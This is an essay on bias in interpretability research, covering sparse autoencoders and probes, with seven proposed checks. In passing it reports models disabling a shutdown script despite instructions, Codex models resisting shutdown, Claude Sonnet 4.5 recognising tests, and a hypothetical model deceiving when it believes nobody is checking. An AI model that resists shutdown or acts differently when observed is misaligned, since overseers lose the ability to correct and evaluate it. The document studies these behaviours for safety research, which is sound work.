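Researchers' own accounts are less systematic than a count, but they can reveal motives a count would miss. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its reasons for changing strategy in December 2025, and its leader gave a talk about them the next day. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalled that in the first half of 2024 the team had "some pretty mediocre metrics" for how well SAEs rebuilt activations in an interpretable form. The team could still try to improve those numbers, but Nanda doubted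 having learned much in those months.

The team says it learned far more once it applied SAEs to specific tasks. The results led it to largely agree with Peng and colleagues that SAEs are better for finding unexpected concepts than for working with known ones. The team doubts it could have reached that conclusion with any confidence by tracking reconstruction and sparsity.

This is the clearest case of a convenient measurement directing research, since the researchers say it happened to them. But they are looking back on it while recommending a new approach. They describe a strong bias among interpretability researchers, themselves included, toward exciting and sophisticated techniques. They find it hard to tell, though, whether too many people are pursuing the complete reverse-engineering of a model, the ambitious goal they have given up.

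Researchers who prefer sophisticated techniques may take on harder measurements than necessary and overlook questions they could answer by changing a prompt. This differs from the streetlight effect, in which researchers study what is easy to measure.

### When reading the model's reasoning was enough

The team illustrates this with a test in which models sometimes resisted shutdown. A model worked through a set of maths problems in a computer terminal, using a command to request each one. It had learned that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it finished the set. The model had access to the shutdown script, and models sometimes disabled the script even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

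Examining the internals of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been expensive, so the researchers first read the reasoning the model wrote as it worked. Gemini appeared confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini complied every time, and they ended the investigation.

This choice of method is hard to fault, but the conclusion is a little less secure, because a model with a mild preference for staying on might also obey a sufficiently clear order. The method also depends on the model's written reasoning reflecting what causes its behavior. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even under the clearer instruction. DeepMind's researchers could only speculate about the reason, because OpenAI doesn't give outsiders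 access to those models' internals.

### Whether to look for mechanisms at all

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott want a bigger change of direction. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare a large model to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking individual molecules. A model's weights can fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind has to leave out nearly everything. It would omit rare cases, which are often where the risks lie. They add that if a paragraph could capture a model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model.

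Hendrycks and Hiscott think the search for mechanisms inside AI models has a poor record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers took months to find components involved in one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, and those components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott suspect that the search continues partly because it attracts "neats", people who like complete and orderly explanations.

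Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about size is a strong objection to trying to explain a whole model, but a much weaker one to explaining a single behaviour. For example, one sentence is enough to say that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in some tests partly because it recognised them, and that finding changed how people should read a safety evaluation. Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly reply that steering vectors, which helped to establish this, belong to the approach they prefer, *representation engineering*, which studies patterns across many neurons instead of tracing individual components. But much of representation engineering relies on linear probes and steering vectors, so a field that took their advice would keep those tools' detection bias.

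According to Barez and colleagues, defenders of the ambitious goal of completely understanding a model argue that partial understanding can't rule out a hidden mechanism for deception. This is true, though nobody has come close to completely understanding a frontier model.

Richard Ngo, a researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, made a different criticism of DeepMind's team in a reply to its post. Ngo argued that choosing projects by expected impact, comparative advantage or payoff within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Ngo's examples were Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted what their theories would lead to, especially before they had them. Ngo added that much of AI safety no longer even aims at work that could solve the problem, but considered DeepMind's approach more principled than most of the work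 that prompted this complaint.

Newton and Darwin are famous because their curiosity led to important discoveries, so their examples don't show how often curiosity leads to them. DeepMind's team anticipated the argument for curiosity-driven research. Its members agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity but disagree about how many. The team still expects the field to have too much of this work already, because researchers enjoy it.

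The Sonnet 4.5 study, which DeepMind's researchers present as a model of their approach, gives Ngo some support. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic did the study, and DeepMind's researchers report that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result but not particularly helpful during the research. His team tends to start from a strange behaviour and try one thing after another until they understand it. DeepMind's researchers consider the team unusually good at this and doubt that most people should work the same way.

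### How proxy tasks could move the bias

DeepMind replaced reconstruction scores with *proxy tasks*, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for goals concerning future ones. Nanda described choosing projects that seem necessary for advanced AI to go well, suit interpretability researchers' skills, and can be studied in current models. The team has openly chosen this last limit, which is a form of the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easiest to look. Nanda points out that researchers can study more as models improve.

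The team acknowledges that researchers can optimise too hard for a proxy task, and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". Suppose 90% of the lies in a benchmark include such an admission, but only 10% of lies in real use do. Detector A catches every lie that includes an admission and no others, while detector B catches 60% of both kinds. A then catches 90% of lies on the benchmark, compared with 60% for B, but only 10% in real use, where B still catches 60%. Researchers who trusted the benchmark would abandon B and work on improving A.

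The team advises people to look for ways a proxy task could mislead them, and to replace the task when it stops tracking the goal. This helps with flaws that somebody thinks of. The team's habit of reviewing exploratory projects after about two weeks could also bias it toward questions that show promise in that time. Even so, proxy tasks are probably an improvement, because people can argue about whether catching admissions matters, whereas the team couldn't say what a slightly lower reconstruction error was worth.

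### Other explanations for the same pattern

Researchers might concentrate on small models and well-defined tasks even if their tools had no influence on them. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, blame incentives. A new method can be enough to get a paper published, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". The field also lacks agreed benchmarks, so researchers who pick easy problems seldom have to show that their work outperforms alternatives. For 21.8% of the submissions to a 2025 workshop on making interpretability actionable, at least one reviewer flagged the work as not actionable enough.

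Cost and access would produce much the same pattern as incentives, because outside researchers can examine the internals only of models they can download and afford to run. Published papers may also give a distorted picture of what company researchers study, because companies publish selectively, as Sharkey and colleagues note.

Starting with easy cases can also be good practice. Image recognition began with handwritten digits and moved on to photographs, a progression that Orgad and colleagues cite as a sign of maturity. If interpretability is following the same path, its researchers should be moving on to harder problems, and some have. By 2026 they had traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters and had used several tools to study whether frontier models recognise tests. Others were still studying simple tasks, such as how a model works out who is given the milk in a sentence.

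DeepMind's team had access to frontier models, far more computing power than a university group and, by its own account, a lot of freedom to choose its work. It still spent months improving a reconstruction score, so a shortage of access, money or freedom probably doesn't explain its choice. The team was more likely drawn by a convenient number, a sophisticated method and a reasonable hope that SAEs would work.

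A university group with a few chips, by contrast, is drawn to free SAE collections because it can't afford to train its own. If cost is the main reason researchers use these collections, releasing them for more models should spread research across those models. If researchers mainly like the method, the same releases would lead to more SAE papers but no more attention to the questions that SAEs handle badly.

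## Checks for tool-driven bias

Google DeepMind's team recognised only in hindsight that it had based the direction of its research on a convenient score. Seven checks could help a team notice sooner whether its tools have affected what it studies and what it finds. The checks won't remove the influence of cost, access or reviewers.

### Where a finding can go wrong

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, begin from the principle that every finding about a model depends on how researchers measured it. In activation patching, for instance, a different score can change which components seem to matter. They add five more principles, each about a gap between what researchers observe and what they conclude:

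1. A tool that returns neurons, directions or circuits doesn't show that these are the right units for explaining the behaviour.
2. The model may not use information that a probe can read.
3. Changing a component can change the behaviour without revealing what the component does.
4. Knowing what each component does leaves open how the components depend on one another.
5. Components can differ between training runs or models while the overall procedure stays the same, and then the procedure is the better explanation.

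Research on birdsong illustrates the third. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts its singing, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The results differ because sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits.

Hu and colleagues ran no experiments, and they see the principles as questions to revisit, not as a fixed checklist. A team that wants to test its own tools also has to decide in advance which results should worry it.

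### 1. List the behaviours before choosing a tool

The team lists the behaviours it most needs to understand, ranks them by how much harm they could do and dates the list. It records why whenever it drops one. Suppose the list starts with misleading a user over a long conversation, behaving differently in tests and refusing dangerous requests. Six months later the team is working only on refusal, and its recorded reasons for dropping the others are "no matched prompts" and "no SAE for this model". These reasons show that the team chose its topic based on the tools it had. Reasons such as "another group is doing this" would be evidence against tool-driven bias.

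People can write down respectable reasons for a choice they made on other grounds, and the ranking may favour behaviours that existing tools have made familiar. A ranking by someone who doesn't use the tools would help with both problems. Dropping a behaviour because nobody can study it yet may be sensible, and the record then shows what the team's results leave out.

Smith and colleagues partly followed this order when they tested SAEs. They wanted a task that could be measured objectively and that mattered to people outside interpretability, so they chose detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). Among tasks that met those criteria, they looked for one where SAEs might have an edge. SAEs still underperformed. Because the task was chosen partly to suit them, this negative result is more convincing, whereas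 a win would have been weaker evidence for SAEs in general.

Researchers can also commit to their later choices in advance. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in models' mathematics, the researchers wrote a short document for each model before computing any result on the held-out data. It specified the data split, the layers, the method for computing the direction, six predictions and the passing threshold for each. They saved it in git, which keeps a dated record of each saved version, and later reported the failures along with the successes.

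*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration is more necessary, rather than pointless as some people think, when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Its reason is that nothing else discourages researchers from trying variations until one works. They can still explore if they label the work as exploratory. But preregistration only guards against bias in answering a question. A team can preregister an easy question as readily as an important one, so it still needs the ranked list.

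### 2. Plant linear and nonlinear features

The team builds artificial activations, or trains a small network, with features of known form. Some are single directions and others are combinations such as an XOR. The team gives all the features the same frequency and effect on the output, then counts how many of each kind the tool recovers. Recovering 90% of the linear features and 20% of the others would be clear evidence of bias, while 20% of both would mean that the tool is poor but, on this evidence, not biased.

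Features are hard to match because a network can give two equally important features very different shares of the variance. If the tool misses the XOR, the cause could be that the XOR is nonlinear or that it accounts for little of the variance. To tell which, the team can also plant linear features that account for little of the variance and check whether the tool finds them.

The definition of recovery can also introduce bias. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* counts a planted feature as found if some dictionary entry has a cosine similarity above 0.8 to it. This works for features that are directions, but an XOR of two features has no direction for an entry to match, so every tool would fail by definition. A fairer score measures whether some entry, or a small group of entries, is active when the feature is present and inactive when it isn't.

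Even a feature that passes this test may be useless for explaining the model. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial languages with known grammars. One language consisted of arithmetic expressions with each operator written before its numbers, so the model has to track how many more expressions it needs. The researchers found an SAE feature that was active exactly when one more expression was needed. They fixed the feature at its highest value, at zero and at the negative of its highest value, and in all the examples they show, the model still wrote the correct number of expressions. Changing a feature for adjectives also had essentially no effect on the model's output.

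A team should therefore count a feature as recovered only if changing the entry also changes the output as expected. The check can test only the structures that the team thinks to plant. A gap in recovery between linear and nonlinear features in artificial data is good evidence that the tool favours one kind, but the gap in a real model could be quite different in size.

### 3. Run the method on random weights and random directions

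The team repeats the whole analysis, including any step that picks the best results, on a copy of the model with random weights. It also repeats steering experiments with random directions of the same length. If these controls score about as well as the originals, the scores don't measure what the team thought they did. This happened when SAEs trained on random networks produced entries with accurate descriptions.

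*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests several controls that need less computation, such as shuffling the labels, rotating the activations at random or resetting a single block of the model. Shuffled labels show how well a probe does when there is nothing to learn, while a model with random weights shows how much of a result was already available from the input. Twenty random copies are enough for a basic test at the 0.05 level, because the lowest possible p-value is then $1/21$, or about 0.048.

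For SAEs, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends training three partly random versions alongside the real one, with the same data and settings, and comparing them on each measure separately. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one A100, a widely used AI chip. At that rate, training one real SAE and its three controls takes about 48 hours, and training all four with three random seeds each takes about six days.

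The result depends on the measure. Partly random SAEs came close to ordinary ones on several general benchmarks, but *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) found a clear difference on a narrow task. The researchers used an SAE to edit a model's representation of the names in sentences like the one about John, Mary and the milk. An SAE with fixed random directions did significantly worse. A team that finds no difference on a broad benchmark should therefore try a specific task before concluding that its SAE has learned nothing.

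We learn little about what a tool misses when it passes this check. It could do much better on a trained model than on a random one and still detect only the simplest tenth of what the trained model has learned.

### False discoveries among thousands of entries

Anyone who searches a large dictionary for entries related to a behaviour will find some that seem related only by chance, just as Bennett and colleagues found voxels that seemed responsive in a dead salmon.

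Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this with *Model-X knockoffs*, a statistical method that compares each entry with a decoy. The decoys have the same pattern of correlations as the real entries, but the researcher generates them without using the labels, so they contain no extra information about the answer. A classifier then learns to predict the labels from the real entries and the decoys together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight it gives entry $j$ and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ the weight it gives the decoy, the entry's score is

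$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

An irrelevant entry is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it. The number of entries that lose by a wide margin is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant ones have won by a wide margin. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below $q$, the researcher picks the lowest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of entries with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number of entries with } W_j \ge t} \le q$$

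Suppose 50 entries beat their decoys by at least 0.2 and 4 lose by at least 0.2. The ratio is $5/50 = 0.1$, so the researcher can report all 50 with $q = 0.1$.

Enkhbayar applied this to a model with 70 million weights and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Of the 512 entries tested, 129 passed at $q = 0.1$. Under the formula, at most 11 can have lost by the same margin, since a twelfth would have raised the ratio to $13/129$, just over 0.1.

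The method doesn't support the paper's conclusion that about 75% of the 512 entries carry no information relevant to the task, because it limits how many irrelevant entries are selected but not how many relevant ones are missed. The 10% limit is also an average over many repetitions of the procedure, so it doesn't guarantee that at most 13 of these particular 129 entries are irrelevant. The decoys come from a bell-shaped distribution, which is only a rough match for SAE entries that are usually zero and never negative.

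A more serious problem for safety work occurs before the test. To make the calculation stable, Enkhbayar kept only the 512 of the SAE's 32,768 features with the highest average activation. This would almost certainly have removed a feature for a hidden goal that is rarely active. The method therefore protects against false discoveries only among the features that were easiest to see.

Knockoffs also test only whether an entry is associated with a label. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that associations in ordinary text generally can't determine what an intervention will do, because the intervention may push activations in directions that ordinary text never does. In their example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the SAE entry that a statistical test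 had ranked first barely changed that probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

Their alternative is to calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activations, which takes one backward pass through the model per prompt. When removing an entry had any effect, this calculation predicted the direction of the effect 91–97% of the time. A linear probe was right 17–35% of the time, worse than a coin toss, probably because it often predicted no change. A team can use knockoffs to shorten a list of candidates, then use this calculation and ablations to find which ones matter.

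### 4. Replace activations with the reconstruction and measure the behaviour

Researchers already put SAE reconstructions back into models, but they usually measure the effect on next-word prediction. *ScopeSAE* (2026) gives the standard score, in which $L$ is the average prediction loss:

$$\text{recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{reconstruction}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

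It is 1 if the reconstruction predicts text as well as the original activations and 0 if it is no better than removing them. A safety team can replace the loss with how often the model shows a behaviour. If $B$ is that rate, the same formula becomes

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{B_{\text{reconstruction}} - B_{\text{removed}}}{B_{\text{original}} - B_{\text{removed}}}$$

All the numbers in the following example are invented. A model refuses 90% of a set of harmful requests. With the activations at one layer removed, it refuses 10%, and with the SAE's reconstruction in their place, it refuses 50%. The recovery is

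$$\frac{50 - 10}{90 - 10} = 50\%$$

The same SAE could recover 95% of the model's performance on ordinary text. If harmful requests make up one passage in a thousand of that text, losing half of the model's performance on them would lower the average by only about 0.05 percentage points.

A large gap between the two scores is a sign of bias, but it may simply mean that the SAE handles conversations badly. The team should check this by running the same test on a harmless behaviour, such as replying in French when asked to. If recovery is 50% for French as well, the SAE is bad at chat in general, but if it is 95%, the SAE has lost something more specific to refusal.

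Several things can distort the result:

- Removing activations can wreck a model, and a model writing nonsense doesn't refuse anything. Replacing the activations with their average does less damage. If the model then refused 30% of requests, recovery would be $(50-30)/(90-30)$, or 33%, with the same SAE.
- A reconstruction that made the model refuse everything would score over 100%, so the team has to test harmless requests as well. (Scores above 1 do occur for prediction loss. *ScopeSAE* reports 1.03.)
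- With only 100 requests, a measured refusal rate of 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, which puts recovery anywhere from about 38% to 63%.
- The model may refuse different requests from before, which the overall rate would hide.

There is good evidence that the usual scores can't stand in for this test. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* trained two SAEs on a small Qwen chat model, one using web text and the other using conversations. On conversations, the web SAE recovered 95.07% of the prediction loss and the chat SAE 96.18%. But the web SAE needed more than 32 entries to rebuild the model's refusal direction better than a single entry from the chat SAE did. Removing the chat SAE's best refusal entry also suppressed refusals more effectively than removing the web SAE's. That comparison concerns the refusal direction, and replacing the activations with each SAE's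 reconstructions and counting refusals would show how much the difference matters in practice.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs trained on activations from the same point in Gemma 3 1B. On three simple tasks, including copying and subject–verb agreement, the SAEs' reconstruction error had a correlation of −0.11 to −0.01 with their mistakes in predicting which way the model's behaviour would change. Reconstruction error was therefore almost no help in choosing the SAE that predicted behaviour better.

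Menon and colleagues measured a behaviour directly by counting how often their models wrote grammatically valid strings. The original models did so over 99% of the time. When the models ran on reconstructions from one SAE design, they did so an average of 99.9% of the time for arithmetic expressions, 92% for simple English sentences and 49% for nested brackets. Changing how the SAE scaled its inputs and outputs reduced all three rates below 1%, so a team should test the exact SAE it plans to use.

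The check can also be done with less compute, without having the model generate text. Smith and colleagues trained one linear probe to detect harmful intent from activations and another to detect it from the SAE's reconstructions of them. The second probe was significantly worse at spotting harmful requests in kinds of prompt it hadn't seen in training, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. Training the SAE further on conversations improved probes that used its entries, but closed only about half of the gap to an ordinary linear probe.

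### 5. Ablate everything found

The team now removes every direction, entry and component it has linked to the behaviour, all at once. If the model still refuses 60% of harmful requests, something the team hasn't found must be able to produce refusals.

Makelov and colleagues did this for whole reconstructions. They replaced each activation $a$ with

$$\bar{a} + (a - \hat{a})$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average activation on the task and $\hat{a}$ is the SAE's reconstruction. This deletes everything the SAE has described and keeps the residual. If the model can still do the task, the residual contains enough information for it. They also ran a version of check 4, putting in the reconstruction alone. SAEs trained on the task's own sentences did well on both tests, and SAEs trained on general text did not.

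A team needs both tests because models often have more than one way to do something. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of a network that copies its input into two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either contains a 1. A tool that finds only A would get a perfect score on check 4, because A is enough to produce the right output. But removing A has no effect on the output, which shows that the tool missed something.

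A team can make the opposite mistake, and think it has found the whole cause, when a behaviour needs two conditions at once. Suppose a model deceives users only when it has something to hide and believes that nobody is checking. A team that has found only the signal for the second condition can remove it and stop the deception completely without knowing anything about the motive. So if removing a signal stops a behaviour, the signal was necessary, but the team may not have found everything else the behaviour depends on.

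A behaviour can also disappear because removing so much has damaged the model. Removing the same number of unrelated entries, and testing unrelated skills, would show whether this has happened. A behaviour can survive the removal because other components compensate. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a planning area that mice have in both halves of the brain. When researchers briefly silenced one side, the pattern of activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it didn't recover before the mouse had to act. In a language model, such a backup might do nothing in ordinary use. A team trying to explain the behaviour could then reasonably leave it out, but a team trying to prevent the behaviour would need to include it.

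Steering cannot replace this check, because Joad and colleagues found that steering along each of several refusal directions had a similar effect on refusal rates.

### 6. Compare linear and nonlinear probes

For each concept, the team trains a linear probe and a small neural network on the same activations. If the network does much better on new examples, the activations may contain the concept in a form that linear tools miss. But the network could also be computing the answer from simpler information, for example by taking the XOR of two features.

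In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control for a probe's capacity. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the same probe to predict it. The model can't have learned these labels, so the probe's success in predicting them shows how much the probe can memorise by itself.

Memorising words isn't the same as combining features, so a closer control for XOR would use two unrelated concepts that a linear probe can already read, such as whether a text mentions an animal and whether it is in the past tense. The team trains both probes to predict the XOR of the two, which the model has little reason to compute. With invented accuracies, the comparison might look like this:

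| What the probe predicts | Linear probe | Small neural network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model's answer is false | 55% | 90% | 35 points |
| Control, if the network is doing the work | 52% | 88% | 36 points |
| Control, if it mostly isn't | 52% | 60% | 8 points |

If the control shows a gain of 36 points, the neural network's advantage on false answers provides no information about the model. A gain of 8 would leave about 27 points unexplained and give the team reason to suspect a nonlinear feature. The team should use the same number of training examples throughout and also test the probes on new kinds of text.

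The check can also give false reassurance. A neural network probe trained on too few examples may do no better than a linear probe even when a nonlinear feature is there. Both probes also need labelled examples, so the check can't find a concept that nobody has named.

Smith and colleagues found that linear probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even on jailbreaks they hadn't been trained on and on harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for an alarming text in capital letters. A single SAE entry couldn't do this even on the training examples. About 20 entries together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new kinds of prompt. The concept was available along a direction, so a preference for linear features doesn't explain the SAE's failure. The probe version of check 4 detected this problem, but check 6 alone would have missed it.

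### 7. Repeat with new runs and different tools

The team retrains its tool with a different random seed and compares the findings, then looks for the same behaviour with a different kind of method. A feature that appears in only one run may reflect how that run happened to divide up the activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that only 30% of features were shared between runs for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 131,000 entries on a layer of Llama 3 8B. SAEs trained with a penalty on total activation strength were more consistent across runs than TopK SAEs.

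Low agreement doesn't always mean the findings are wrong. Two runs can divide the same space differently, and a single dominant direction can distort the comparison. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, at positions with extreme activations, SAEs in three models used about 63 of their 64 active entries on features that partly followed that direction. A team should therefore compare subspaces and effects on behaviour as well as individual entries.

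High agreement can mislead too, because two runs of the same tool miss the same things. For example, five SAEs trained on web text could all lack a feature for refusal. Agreement is stronger evidence when an SAE, a natural language autoencoder and a search through varied prompts all point to the same hidden behavior, though the first two both learn by reconstructing activations and may miss some of the same things.

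Using two different kinds of tools also allows a rough estimate of how much both have missed. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish appear in the next. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an SAE reveals 20 bad habits in a model and a prompt search reveals 15, with 10 on both lists. The SAE found two thirds of the habits that the prompt search found. If it also found two thirds of all the bad habits, there are 30 in total. Together the two methods have found 25, so about 5 remain. This assumes that the methods miss things independently. If both tend to miss the same subtle habits, the overlap is larger than it would otherwise be, and the true total is higher than 30.

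### What researchers have tried, and what it costs

Most of these checks exist in some form, but researchers have usually run them one at a time, often on simple tasks:

| Check | What researchers have tried | What is mainly a proposal | Cost for a small team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List behaviours first | Preregistered predictions | A ranked list with reasons for every omission | A few hours |
| 2. Plant features | Linear features, and some nonlinear ones, in artificial data | A comparison that matches their frequency and effect | Low with small networks |
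| 3. Random controls | Random weights, directions and dictionaries | | Very low for shuffled labels; about 12 hours on one chip for each SAE |
| 4. Replace and measure | Artificial grammars and a task about names | Routine use on safety behaviours | Moderate, with an open model and a public SAE |
| 5. Ablate everything | The same task about names, and known refusal directions | Removing everything linked to a complex behaviour | Similar to check 4 |
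| 6. Compare probes | Both kinds of probe, with controls for memorising | The XOR control | Low once the team has saved the activations |
| 7. Repeat | New runs of the same tool | Estimating what unlike tools have both missed | High if the team has to train large SAEs |

Knockoffs also take little compute, since they mostly require fitting a classifier to a few hundred entries, but the test on film reviews used one small model and one random seed.

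One person can do some of these checks. Leung (2026), in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, repeated the refusal experiment on a chat model with 1.5 billion weights and included a random direction of the same length for comparison. Removing the refusal direction made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, but removing the random one didn't. Leung had earlier tried another model but couldn't run the test on it.

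A small team might reasonably start with the ranked list, the random controls that need little compute, and check 4. For check 4, it could run the model on 500 harmful requests three times, once with the original activations, once with the reconstruction, and once with the activations replaced by their average. A small open model can produce these 1,500 short answers, plus a similar number for harmless requests, in a day or less on one chip. Check 5 can use the same requests.

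Outsiders can't run most of these checks on a company's private model. They can list behaviours, test a tool on planted features and study the model's answers, but checks 3 to 6 and most of check 7 need the model's activations or weights. The company's staff could run check 4 on a frontier model and publish the recovery for each safety behaviour without releasing the weights.
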